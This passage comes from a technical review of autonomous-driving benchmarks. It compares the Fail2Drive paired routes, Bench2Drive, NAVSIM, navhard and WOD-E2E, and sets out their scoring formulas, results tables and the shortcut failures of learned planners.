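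Better-controlled evidence indicates that practising in a new city helps a planner drive there. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* starts with a planner that imitates drivers in one nuPlan city, then trains it through self-play in the target city. This gave better combinations of success and realism in all three transfers tested, including Boston to Singapore. CaRL had no opportunity for such practice on DeepPlan.

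Planners trained by imitation can improve too. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) measured how far a diffusion planner's paths lay to the side of the human driver's in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. Fine-tuning on the three American cities, without any data from Singapore, reduced the error from 8.64 metres to 5.60. A path 5.6 metres off is still useless for driving, but the improvement means part of the gap came from how the planner was trained on familiar cities. Training CaRL's network by imitation, on the same scenes and with the same controls, would show how much of its advantage comes from practice.

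## Matched pairs of familiar and altered routes: Fail2Drive

Fail2Drive, a benchmark released in April 2026, has each system drive the same stretch of road twice, once under conditions it could have met in training and once with a single alteration. Moving to new cities in DeepPlan, by contrast, changed many things at once, including the road layout and the number of pedestrians. Most of the systems tested on Fail2Drive are end-to-end, so the benchmark needs a simulator that renders sensor data.

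### CARLA and Bench2Drive

That simulator is CARLA, the usual choice for closed-loop tests of end-to-end systems. It simulates towns, weather and traffic, along with scripted events such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. The CARLA leaderboard uses routes of 7 to 10 kilometres with many events on each. According to *Bench2Drive* (2024), the systems of the time scored below 10 out of 100 on those routes, which made them hard to compare.

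Bench2Drive uses 220 short routes instead, five for each of 44 scenario types, such as merging into traffic or getting past a parked car. A failure on a short route is much easier to trace to one event. The benchmark reports a driving score and a success rate. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for LEAD*, give the formula for the driving score on one route:

driving score = percentage of the route completed × one penalty factor per infraction

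The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for ignoring a stop sign. The success rate is the share of routes that a system completes without any infraction. Neither measure includes CARLA's penalty for driving too slowly.

Suppose a construction site blocks the ego vehicle's lane halfway along the route. The ego vehicle pulls out too early, hits an oncoming car, ignores a stop sign and reaches the end of the route. Its driving score is 100 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 48, and the route counts as a failure. If it had stayed behind the site until time ran out, it would have scored at most 50 and also failed. In nuPlan, an at-fault collision with the oncoming car would have reduced the score to 0.

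### Near-perfect scores on known types of scene

SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives with a single front camera, has a driving score of 85.1 and a success rate of 67.3% on Bench2Drive, which was among the best results of 2025. In November 2026, *AgentMoT* (Huang, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reported a driving score of 94.5 and a success rate of 85.5%. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported the highest scores, at 97.7 and 92.7%. These are slightly better than the scores of PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert that reads the simulator's true state and that many of these systems learned to imitate.

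ROSE-Drive leaves an existing driving model unchanged and adds hand-written skills that can take over its speed or steering. Coding agents revise these skills after studying failed drives on 82 of Bench2Drive's 220 routes. On the other 138, the driving model AutoMoT succeeded 93.5% of the time with or without ROSE-Drive, so the whole gain came from those 82. They included the routes that were hard for AutoMoT, which left little to improve on the rest. A newer version of Bench2Drive, with 220 different routes of the same 44 types, provides better evidence. ROSE-Drive raised success there from 73.1% to 95.0% on the 160 routes that the team hadn't used.

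Small differences in success rate are weak evidence that one system is better than another, because the test has only 220 routes. *TrajWAM* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 69% to 81% for a system that succeeded on 166 of them.

Scores on short routes also don't show how penalties compound over a longer drive. A system that hits another vehicle on one short route in three and otherwise drives perfectly has an average driving score of 87. If ten such stretches form one long route, the penalties multiply and the average falls to about 24. SimLingo fails on about a third of the short routes, and it scores 22 on Longest6 v2, a CARLA test with routes roughly ten times as long. The match is partly luck, because Longest6 v2 also penalises slow driving.

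### Two rules that earn the same score

CARLA's standard construction site has a warning sign and a set of traffic cones in a fixed arrangement. An imitation-learned system could learn to change lanes when something blocks its lane, or whenever it detects that sign. The second rule is called a shortcut because it gives the right answer in training for the wrong reason. Both rules work equally well as long as every construction site has the sign.

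Bench2Drive can't distinguish these rules because its training clips and test routes cover the same 44 scenario types, although the routes themselves differ. SimLingo scored slightly higher on the newer set of routes (86.6) than on the older one (85.1), so it evidently hadn't memorised particular routes. But the new routes reuse the same types of event, so a system that relies on the sign would do well on them too.

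### What the pairs hold constant

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, built 100 pairs of routes to find such shortcuts. The routes average 219 metres and lie on CARLA's validation map, which covers about 100 square kilometres. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting positions and traffic settings. The alterations fall into 17 classes and four groups:

- **Obstacles to drive around:** cars parked at odd angles, construction sites with parts missing or replaced, and objects that CARLA doesn't normally put on the road.
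- **Reasons to brake:** animals in place of pedestrians, partly covered stop signs, a car ahead that brakes without brake lights, an ordinary car that takes the right of way where CARLA normally has an emergency vehicle, and pedestrians who emerge from behind unfamiliar objects.
- **Unfamiliar behaviour:** a completely blocked road, a wall across the road, pedestrians walking in the lane, and a pedestrian who crosses while the ego vehicle is passing a construction site.
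- **Distractions:** construction beside the road or in the opposite lane, pictures of a child or a red light, objects that leave enough room to pass, and crowds on the pavement. The system should drive on normally.

The familiar half of each pair separates the effect of the alterations from the effect of roads and a mix of scenes that differ from Bench2Drive's. HiP-AD, which drives with six cameras, has a driving score of 86.8 on Bench2Drive, 74.1 on the familiar routes and 67.1 on the altered routes. PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that receives true object positions from the simulator, scores 92.4, 87.8 and 73.3. Both systems score between 19 and 20 points lower on the altered routes than on Bench2Drive, but the alterations account for 7 points of HiP-AD's drop and 14.5 points of PlanT 2.0's.

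The pairing works less well for some classes than for others. When an animal replaces a pedestrian, the ego vehicle has to brake on both routes, and the main difference is how familiar the obstacle is. The wall, the blocked road and the pedestrians in the lane have no counterpart on the familiar route, where the ego vehicle only has to drive along the road. These pairs compare an easy task with a harder one, so they again mix difficulty with unfamiliarity.

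### How much the systems lost

Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned systems three times each, none of them trained on the new scenes. The last row of the table gives the results for a rule-based expert.

| System | What it receives | Success, familiar | Success, altered | Driving score, familiar | Driving score, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 24.7 | 24.5 |
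| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 47.5 | 44.0 |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 53.0 | 51.2 |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 74.1 | 67.1 |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 82.6 | 71.7 |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 83.3 | 75.4 |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 87.8 | 73.3 |
| PDMLite-F2D | True simulator state | 97.0% | 95.3% | 95.6 | 94.0 |

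The success rates of the seven learned systems fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms and 15 percentage points in absolute terms. SimLingo's success rate fell from 79.3% to 55.0%, a drop of 24.3 percentage points and a relative drop of 30.6%.

Relative falls in success rate are hard to compare between strong and weak systems, because a system that already fails on the familiar route cannot do worse on the altered one. Orion's fall is the smallest, at 11.5%, but it succeeded on only about half of the familiar routes. It lost about six routes per 100, which could be due to chance. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 lost 24 and 27 per 100, far too many to be due to chance.

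Driving scores fell much less than success rates, by 13.2% for SimLingo and 9.5% for TransFuser++, because of how the score is calculated. A collision with a vehicle turns a success into a failure but takes only 40 points off the driving score if the car still finishes the route. SimLingo's driving score fell by 10.9 points while its success rate fell by 24.3, so each additional failure took off about 45 points on average, roughly the penalty for one collision. Someone who looks only at driving scores could easily mistake a large increase in crashes for a slight loss of quality.

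### True positions don't prevent the failures

PlanT 2.0 had the largest relative fall in success rate, at 31.8%, even though it doesn't have to recognise anything in camera images. Poor perception therefore can't fully explain the failures on altered routes.

*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) also found, on ordinary Bench2Drive routes, that true positions help less than one might expect. The researchers swapped inputs between PLUTO, the planner from the nuPlan comparisons, and VAD, an end-to-end system with cameras. PLUTO's driving score fell only from 64.7 to 61.4 when it used VAD's camera-based features instead of the true scene data. VAD's score rose from 44.3 to 48.8 when it received the true data. The test covered only two designs, and PLUTO performed far below its best. Scores also depend heavily on how a planner is adapted. Diffusion Planner's score on the same routes rose from 37.8 to 58.8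 when the researchers cropped long lanes to the part near the car.

### Blocked roads and a printed wall

Gerstenecker and colleagues looked more closely at the four learned systems that drove the familiar routes reliably. They combined driving score and success rate into a harmonic mean, 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR), which is low if either value is low and 0 if no drive succeeds. These are the values on the altered routes, with the relative change from the familiar ones in brackets:

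| Group | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles to drive around | 41 (−27%) | 46 (−32%) | 40 (−31%) | 36 (−44%) |
| Reasons to brake | 71 (−6%) | 71 (−9%) | 77 (−8%) | 87 (−6%) |
| Unfamiliar behaviour | 43 (−47%) | 31 (−64%) | 47 (−44%) | 37 (−60%) |
| Distractions | 82 (+4%) | 87 (−6%) | 94 (−2%) | 83 (−14%) |

Scores fell most in situations where the car should stop and wait. On the fully blocked routes, trucks, vans or hay bales close the whole road for 60 seconds and then disappear. PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean fell by 69.5% on these routes. TransFuser++ had the smallest fall, 26.7%, but in one example it detected the vehicle across the road and still planned to continue at full speed. In CARLA's standard scenes, the car can always get past an obstacle, so the training data contain almost no examples of waiting for a road to clear.

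In the wall scenes, a large wall stands across the road, and four of the five walls carry a full-size photograph of a road. All four systems drove the empty road almost perfectly, but none succeeded on any route with a wall. SimLingo mistook one photograph for real road and identified a car in it. At another wall, it tried to change lanes, although the wall blocked both lanes. The photographs can't explain every failure, because the fifth wall is plain brick, PlanT 2.0 doesn't use images, and TransFuser++ has lidar, which measures the distance to a wall regardless of what is printed on it.

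These five pairs account for about 5 points of each system's overall fall in success rate, more than a third of HiP-AD's 14 points. Excluding the printed wall as too far-fetched would therefore make the gaps noticeably smaller, but wouldn't eliminate them.

Pedestrians walking in the lane are much more plausible. The ego vehicle should follow slowly or overtake with enough room. SimLingo's harmonic mean fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it hit someone in 87% of the drives. It slowed down at first, but its language output often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there. The systems had learned to follow vehicles, but this skill didn't carry over to people on foot. The systems tended to come too close and then collide when the pedestrians paused.

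### Construction sites without their sign or cones

The altered construction sites give the most direct evidence of shortcuts. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the main warning sign, TransFuser++'s harmonic mean fell from 33 to 0 and SimLingo's from 76 to 56. When they removed the cones but left the sign, PlanT 2.0's fell from 100 to 0, even though it received the exact positions of the remaining objects, all of which were familiar.

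These figures rest on very few routes. Most of the 17 classes have only five pairs, and the construction class divides its pairs among several variants. In addition, TransFuser++ failed most of the time with the sign in place. For PlanT 2.0, however, the distraction scenes test the opposite case, in which the planner's lane is free. PlanT 2.0 swerved around a construction site in the next lane, and it did the same for a single mailbox on the centre line, where CARLA might have put a cone. Because it also ignored a blocked lane when there were no cones, it is probably responding to cones rather than to free space.

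Objects that CARLA doesn't normally put on the road caused the lowest scores among the obstacles. The harmonic mean was between 11 and 12 for HiP-AD, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0, and 23 for TransFuser++. In one example, the obstacle is clearly visible in TransFuser++'s lidar data, but the system doesn't mark any object there. The way the new objects are rendered can't be the main problem, since many of them come from the same source as CARLA's own objects.

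Similarly, when a car was parked at an odd angle, HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often detected it but reported it at CARLA's usual parking angle. TransFuser++ sometimes got past the car anyway because the manoeuvre it had learned happened to be wide enough.

### Changes that did little harm

The harmonic mean fell much less, by an average of 7.2%, when the alteration changed only how something the systems had to brake for looked. Stickers or snow on stop signs made no difference to three of the four systems. SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% of drives because it stopped too far from the line for CARLA's rules, although it still recognised the signs.

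HiP-AD and TransFuser++ usually braked for animals with long, visible legs, such as deer and zebras, but often misclassified or ignored pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD tended to mislabel the long-legged animals as pedestrians, which still led it to brake. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided more often when an ordinary car took the right of way in place of an emergency vehicle, apparently because they had learned that only emergency vehicles ignore priority.

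Distractions rarely caused failures either. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 drove about 10% slower when something irrelevant was near the road, but neither driving score nor success rate directly penalises slower driving.

The results show that these systems can extend a learned response to a new trigger if it looks enough like the old one. They are much worse at producing a response that was never needed in the training data. But Fail2Drive tests only one altered version of each route, so it can't show how different an obstacle has to be before a system stops reacting to it.

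### What the rule-based expert's 95.3% shows

PDMLite-F2D succeeded on 95.3% of the altered routes, 1.7 points less than on the familiar ones. Gerstenecker and colleagues extended PDM-Lite's hand-written rules specifically to handle the new scenes, so this score doesn't measure how well a rule-based planner handles scenes it wasn't designed for. PDM-Closed's failures on interPlan show that such a planner can fail in situations its rules don't cover.

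Fail2Drive includes the expert to show that its routes are solvable, and the expert's results show that at most a few of the altered routes could be impossible. interPlan has no such reference, so it is unclear whether some of its dense lane changes are possible.

But the expert knows the exact position of every object, including the wall behind the photograph. Its success proves that a safe drive is possible, but a system with one camera might not recognise the need for it in time. Limited sensing is a weaker explanation for the failures of PlanT 2.0 and TransFuser++, since true object positions or lidar should reveal that something is in the way.

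### Does it matter that CARLA looks artificial?

CARLA's graphics are far from photorealistic, and some of the obstacles, such as a crocodile or a wall with a road printed on it, are very rare in real driving. Gerstenecker and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't transfer directly to real roads and that long-tail testing can never be complete. But they argue that the pairs measure a relative loss. Both routes look equally artificial, so poor graphics alone can't explain why a system succeeds on one and fails on the other. They also argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary, though not sufficient, for robustness on real roads.

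The paired routes are convincing evidence that shortcuts exist, but they don't show how large the gap would be in a system trained on real traffic. Gerstenecker and colleagues point out that CARLA uses the same scenarios for training and testing, and a system that has encountered only one design of construction site is unlikely to learn anything more general. Recordings from real cities contain many designs, so a company's system could still rely on shortcuts, but probably not on a single sign.

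A system trained only on real images might fail in CARLA because the simulated images differ from its training data, yet still drive well on the road, so the claim that robustness in CARLA is necessary is too strong. The claim is more reasonable for systems trained in CARLA. If such a system drives into hay bales in the simulator it was trained in, its Bench2Drive score is no reason to expect it to do better elsewhere.

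### Later entries

Several newer systems have higher success rates on the altered routes. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists some of them alongside its own system, which adds a small switch to SimLingo that controls when it puts its reasoning into words. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026), published in August, presents another improved version of SimLingo.

| System | Bench2Drive driving score | Success, familiar | Success, altered | Relative fall |
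|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeDrive | 96.3 | 95.0% | 75.0% | 21% |
| TFv6 | 95.0 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 24% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 92.4 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 32% |
| BLUE | 90.6 | 84.0% | 59.0% | 30% |
| RoG-DAgger | 90.1 | 80.3% | 63.0% | 22% |
| BevAD | 88.1 | 83.3% | 68.7% | 18% |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 79.3% | 55.0% | 31% |

The two systems with the highest Bench2Drive scores also do best on the altered routes, but the rankings differ among the other systems. BevAD scores 4 points lower than PlanT 2.0 on Bench2Drive but succeeds on almost 11 percentage points more of the altered routes. BLUE scores 5.5 points higher than SimLingo on Bench2Drive, but its relative drop on Fail2Drive is almost the same. Even BridgeDrive fails on a quarter of the altered routes.

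RoG-DAgger is a form of DAgger, in which an expert corrects the learner's own driving. Zhong and colleagues let SimLingo drive CARLA's training routes. In one set of runs, a rule-based expert took over after an infraction, and the researchers also computed what the car should have done just before it. In another, the expert took over earlier, when braking could no longer prevent a collision but changing path still could. Training on about 51,000 of these examples, mixed with SimLingo's original data, raised success on the altered routes from 55% to 63%.

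The training data included none of Fail2Drive's scenes, so the improvement comes from better general driving, not practice on the test. Extra corrective training of any kind may explain part of the improvement, because a comparison system with simpler rules for when the expert takes over reached 58.3%. The gains were largest for unfamiliar behaviour, where the harmonic mean rose from 31 to 62. RoG-DAgger succeeded on 80% of the fully blocked routes but only 20% of those with a wall.

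Its driving score on the wall routes was still 68.5. If its one successful drive scored about 100, the four failures averaged about 61, close to the score for finishing a route with one collision. The wall disappears after a minute, so a car that has hit it can still finish the route and earn the remaining points.

RoG-DAgger also did worse than SimLingo on distractions, where its harmonic mean fell from 87 to 81. Zhong and colleagues suspect that it has become too cautious near oddly placed construction sites and runs out of time. Learning to stop for unfamiliar things makes unnecessary stops more likely, and a test without distraction scenes would not have shown this drawback.

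ROSE-Drive has the highest figures, but Huang, Wang and colleagues average the familiar and altered routes, and they used 68 of the 200 routes to revise the skills. With BridgeDrive as the driving model, the revised system succeeded on 96.5% of all routes, about the same as PDMLite-F2D, whose rules also come from people who knew the scenes. Fail2Drive forbids training on its routes. ROSE-Drive's networks stayed fixed, but revising the code around them after watching failures on those routes gives an advantage similar to training on them.

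The version of ROSE-Drive from before those revisions is a fairer test. It raised SimLingo's success rate over all 200 routes from 67.2% to 80.0%. Even if it solved every familiar route, it must have succeeded on at least 60% of the altered ones, compared with 55% for SimLingo alone. Part of that gain could come from the lidar that ROSE-Drive adds to SimLingo's single camera.

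## Scoring plans against recorded driving: NAVSIM and what it predicts

Fail2Drive can put a wall across a road because CARLA generates every camera image. Recorded driving provides real images, but only from where the recording car went. If the tested system would have steered elsewhere, no recording shows what its cameras would have captured next. Most benchmarks built on recorded images therefore score the system's plan for the next few seconds, then move to another scene. These open-loop tests are fast and repeatable, but their scores are useful only if they predict how well a system drives.

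### Distance from the human path

The usual score was the displacement error, the average distance between the positions in a plan and the positions the human driver reached at the same moments. Its weakness became obvious on nuScenes, a collection of recordings made for tasks such as object detection. According to *NAVSIM* (2024), about 75% of nuScenes scenes involve only driving straight ahead, and a small network that received only the car's own motion, without camera images, matched the lowest published errors. Most competing planners also received a left, straight or right command derived from where the human driver ended up, which revealed part of the answer.

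In 2023, Dauner and colleagues ran the same planners in open and closed loop on Val14. nuPlan's open-loop score, which measures displacement and heading errors, ranked several of them in nearly the opposite order to the closed-loop score:

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed loop, log replay | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
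| PDM-Closed | 44 | 93 | 92 |
| IDM alone | 38 | 76 | 77 |

PDM-Open's only inputs are the centre line of its route and the car's own past motion. It had the best open-loop score in the comparison, but in one closed-loop scene that Dauner and colleagues illustrate, it extrapolated its small errors until the car left the road.

PDM-Hybrid is the clearest example of how weakly the open-loop score can relate to driving. It adds a learned correction to PDM-Closed's plan, but only to the part more than two seconds ahead, and nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds. The correction raised the open-loop score from 44 to 84 without changing how the car drove. Part of the mismatch arises because nuPlan scores plans up to eight seconds ahead, so errors over a shorter period might predict driving better.

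Results from CARLA give little reason to expect displacement errors to predict how well end-to-end systems drive. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared the errors of seven such systems with their driving scores on Bench2Drive's short routes. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean smaller errors always go with better driving, but the figures in their table give −0.14. When TCP, which did worst on both measures, is excluded, the systems with larger errors tended to drive slightly better. Seven systems are too few to distinguish any of these correlations from zero.

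### What NAVSIM checks instead

Dauner and several co-authors later helped build NAVSIM, which keeps the real images but scores a plan by what would happen if the car followed it, rather than by its distance from the human driver's path. The tested system receives camera images, and optionally lidar data, from a recorded moment in the nuPlan dataset and plans four seconds ahead. NAVSIM then simulates the plan much as nuPlan does with log replay, except that the system cannot revise it.

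score = 100 × NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

The terms for at-fault collisions (NC), drivable area (DAC), time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C) work much as they do in nuPlan's closed-loop score. A collision while the ego vehicle is standing still doesn't count. Ego progress (EP) differs because NAVSIM compares the distance covered with the distance PDM-Closed could safely cover, rather than with the human driver's distance.

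In the lane-change example, a cautious plan stays behind the truck and covers 60% of the reference distance. It gets full marks on every other term, so it scores 100 × 1 × 1 × (5 + 2 + 3) / 12 = 83. A faster plan moves left at once and covers the full distance, but it touches the passing car, which makes NC and therefore the whole score 0. If the faster plan had narrowly missed the car and lost only the TTC term, it would have scored 100 × (0 + 2 + 5) / 12 = 58.

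A car that never moves also scores 58, because progress is the only term it loses. nuPlan's closed-loop score gives such a car 0 because it requires a minimum amount of progress, which NAVSIM doesn't. NAVSIM also measures progress relative to PDM-Closed, which can't change lanes, so a plan that follows the truck and misses the turn can still earn nearly full marks for progress.

The NAVSIM team removed scenes in which keeping the same speed and heading scored above 80, because easy scenes like these had made nuScenes uninformative. They also removed scenes in which the human driver scored below 80, mainly to get rid of faulty labels, though this probably also removed some scenes that were too hard for the driver. On the remaining test set of about 12,000 scenes, called navtest, constant speed and heading scores 21, a network given only the car's own motion and its left, straight or right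 command scores 66, and the human driver scores 95. The best end-to-end systems in the original comparison scored 84, so using the sensors clearly helped.

### Eight systems on two benchmarks

Wang and colleagues also tested whether NAVSIM scores predict closed-loop driving. They collected published results for 15 systems and found complete figures for eight:

| System | NAVSIM score | Collision term (NC) | Progress term (EP) | Bench2Drive driving score |
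|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

They report a rank correlation of 0.90, which is easy to check with Spearman's formula:

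ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. WoTE, Hydra-MDP and UniAD have the same rank on both benchmarks. SafeDrive drops from third to fifth, and the other four systems each move by one place. The squared differences add up to 4 + 4 × 1 = 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/504 = 0.905.

That correlation is much stronger than the one for displacement error, but with only eight systems the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.5. NAVSIM also uses real images while Bench2Drive uses simulated ones, so each system presumably had to be trained separately for each benchmark. If so, the correlation shows that designs that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the other, but not that a particular trained network will drive well.

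The correlation also depends on which systems are included. The survey by Yang and colleagues lists three others with scores on both benchmarks, AutoVLA (89.1 on NAVSIM and 78.8 on Bench2Drive), DriveDPO (90.0 and 62.0) and EvaDrive (94.9 and 65.0). EvaDrive matches the human driver's score on NAVSIM but ranks seventh of the eleven systems on Bench2Drive. Adding these three lowers the correlation from 0.90 to 0.63. The lower figure may be too low, because Wang and colleagues left out systems that they knew had used different configurations on the two benchmarks, while the survey lists results as reported.

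### Why progress predicted better than collision avoidance

Wang and colleagues also correlated each term separately with the driving score. The correlation was 0.83 for progress and only 0.45 for collision avoidance. This difference does not show that avoiding collisions matters less.

The eight systems hardly differ in how often they collide. Seven of them have a collision term between 97.8 and 98.6, a spread of 0.8 points. When the NAVSIM team trained TransFuser three times with identical settings, its collision term varied by 0.3 points, so chance in training could account for a good part of these differences. The progress term ranges over 12.6 points across the systems and varied by 1.2 when TransFuser was retrained. Progress predicts better at least partly because it separates these systems more reliably.

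SafeDrive is the exception, with the best collision term by far but only the fifth-best driving score. Leaving it out raises the correlation for collisions from 0.45 to about 0.67. Wang and colleagues attribute its drop in rank to excessive caution, which earns a high score in NAVSIM but causes timeouts and penalties for slow driving on Bench2Drive.

Their own data fit this explanation poorly. SafeDrive made more progress in NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which overtook it on Bench2Drive. They also used a version of Bench2Drive's scoring that leaves the slow-driving penalty out of the driving score. SafeDrive might still have waited too long for gaps in CARLA's reactive traffic, but nobody has published a check of its failed routes. Chance may also have contributed, since the same system's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs and SafeDrive finished 7 points behind Hydra-NeXt.

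With eight systems, the 95% range is roughly 0.3 to 0.97 for the progress correlation and −0.4 to 0.9 for the collision correlation, so we can't conclude that progress is the better predictor. Wang and colleagues found that multiplying only the drivable-area and progress terms also gives a correlation of 0.90. This formula ranks these eight systems as well as the full one, but because it has no collision term, it would badly overrate a fast system that often crashed.

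### A second plan from a nearby position

NAVSIM's original test starts every plan from a position that the recording car reached. It therefore can't show whether a system recovers from its own errors. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a second plan to test this:

1. Before any system is tested, the team picks positions around the point that the human driver reached after four seconds. They lie up to 2 metres to either side and at 5-metre intervals along the road. Software renders camera images for each position using Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a recorded scene from many small, soft-edged blobs of colour.
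2. The tested system plans four seconds ahead from the real images. The simulator carries out the plan, with IDM cars as traffic, and scores it.
3. The system plans another four seconds from each prepared view, and the simulator scores these plans too. In the team's main experiment, there were about 12 views per scene.
4. The second-stage scores are averaged, with the most weight on views close to where the first plan ended.
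5. The first score is multiplied by this average.

The weight of a view at distance d from the end of the first plan is

w = exp(−d² / (2σ²)), with σ² = 0.1

Suppose the first plan scores 0.8 and ends 0.1 metres from one view and 0.4 metres from another. In metres, these distances give weights of 0.95 and 0.45. If the system scores 0.9 from the nearer view and 0 from the farther one, its weighted average is 0.61 and its total is 0.8 × 0.61 = 0.49.

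The weights fall off so steeply that the nearest view usually determines the result. The views are 5 metres apart along the road, so even the nearest one can be more than 2 metres from where the plan ends and still get almost all the weight. The system therefore continues from a place that only approximates the one it would have reached.

Cao and colleagues compared this test with eight-second closed-loop simulations in nuPlan, using 83 planners. The test's scores had a linear correlation of 0.89 with the closed-loop scores, compared with 0.83 when only a single plan was scored. The test needed 13 plans per scene, while the closed-loop simulation needed 80.

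This evidence is much broader than the comparison of eight systems, but it has limits. Most of the 83 planners are variants of a few basic designs, including some that only keep a constant speed, and the large differences in quality between planners make a high correlation easier to achieve. The team also chose the weighting after comparing how well several options matched the closed-loop scores, which probably inflates the correlation slightly. The planners received true object positions, so the comparison didn't test the rendered images. The closed-loop simulation used nuPlan's scoring, and Cao and colleagues don't claim that their test predicts driving on real roads.

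A separate check of the images used a camera-based system trained only on real ones. It scored 62.3 on the real first-stage images, 61.0 on rendered copies of them and 44.2 on the rendered views from displaced positions. It recognised roads and vehicles about equally well in both sets of rendered images, so the drop in score on the displaced views seems to come mostly from the unfamiliar position rather than poor image quality.

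### Ordinary scores and navhard scores

Navhard, the public version of the two-stage test, has 450 difficult starting scenes, such as unprotected turns and dense traffic. Its scoring adds terms for traffic lights, driving direction, lane keeping and smooth changes between successive plans. It does not penalize a violation that the human driver also committed. *Code WAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reports ordinary and navhard scores for its own system and for DiffusionDrive. The table's other two rows come from Yang and colleagues' survey, and its middle column uses the newer scoring with a single plan per scene.

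| System | navtest, original scoring | navtest, newer scoring | navhard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeWAM | 93.6 | 92.1 | 50.6 |
| EponaV2 | 90.4 | 88.9 | 52.0 |
| SpanVLA | 90.3 | 86.4 | 40.1 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 | 84.5 | 27.5 |

EponaV2 and SpanVLA are nearly tied under the original scoring but 12 points apart on navhard. CodeWAM leads EponaV2 by 3 points on ordinary scenes and trails it slightly on hard ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that scores on ordinary scenes are now too close together to distinguish real progress from chance, and recommend harder tests such as navhard.

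Part of the drop from about 90 to 50 occurs because navhard multiplies two scores. A system that averaged 80 on each plan would score roughly 64. Navhard scores are straightforward to compare only with each other.

In March 2026, PDM-Closed, which receives true object positions, led Cao and colleagues' navhard table with a score of 56.6. It had an advantage because navhard measures progress against PDM-Closed's own, which automatically gives it full marks for progress. The best camera-based system in the table, DrivoR, scored 54.5. Chen and colleagues later raised DrivoR's score to 56.7 without retraining it, by adding a check for consistency with the previous plan when choosing among its proposed plans. That check closely resembles one of navhard's comfort terms, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean safer driving.

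Some of the highest ordinary scores depend on information that no car would have. *NativeDrive* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.8 when its system submits a single plan and 93.8 when it submits six and the benchmark's scorer keeps the best one for each scene. The scorer uses data on how other road users moved after the plan began. The higher score shows that a good plan was often among the six, but the system would still have to choose it without that data.

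### Rare scenes from Waymo's recordings

navhard makes recorded scenes harder by moving the car. Waymo instead searched its recordings for situations that were already unusual. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe the resulting set of 4,021 segments, each 20 seconds long. They include construction workers directing traffic, cyclists losing control and furniture or animals on the road.

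The search combined hand-written rules with a language model used to find unusual objects. In one set of logs covering 6.4 million miles, it selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of those, or about 0.03% of the total. This makes WOD-E2E a much better sample of rare real events than NAVSIM, although it can include only the kinds of event that the rules or the language model could detect and the reviewers judged unusual.

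For each segment, a person selects the critical moment, when the event has become visible and the driver or automated vehicle has begun to respond. Another model generates up to 64 five-second trajectories from that moment, and software narrows them to about a dozen. Trained raters choose three, including at least one that shows good driving. Each chosen trajectory starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when several problems occur together.

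A tested system receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and a left, straight or right command. Its plan earns points for being close to a highly rated trajectory. At three seconds, the plan gets that trajectory's full rating if it is within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise. At five seconds, the limits are 1.8 and 7.2 metres. They shrink to as little as half at low speeds. Outside the limits, the rating falls quickly:

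score = rating × 0.1^(r − 1)

Here r is the larger of the two errors, sideways or lengthwise, divided by its limit. The software takes the best result among the three trajectories at each of the two times. It then averages these two results and raises any result below 4 to 4.

Suppose raters gave 10 points to a trajectory that slows for a fallen scooter, and the car is travelling at 6.2 m/s, a speed at which the limits are 75% of their full size. A plan that is within the limits at three seconds scores 10 there. At five seconds it is 8.1 metres too far ahead and the limit is 5.4 metres, so r = 1.5 and the score is 10 × 0.1^0.5 = 3.2. If the plan is even further from the other two trajectories, its final score is 6.6, the average of 10 and 3.2.

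### A human rating is still a distance

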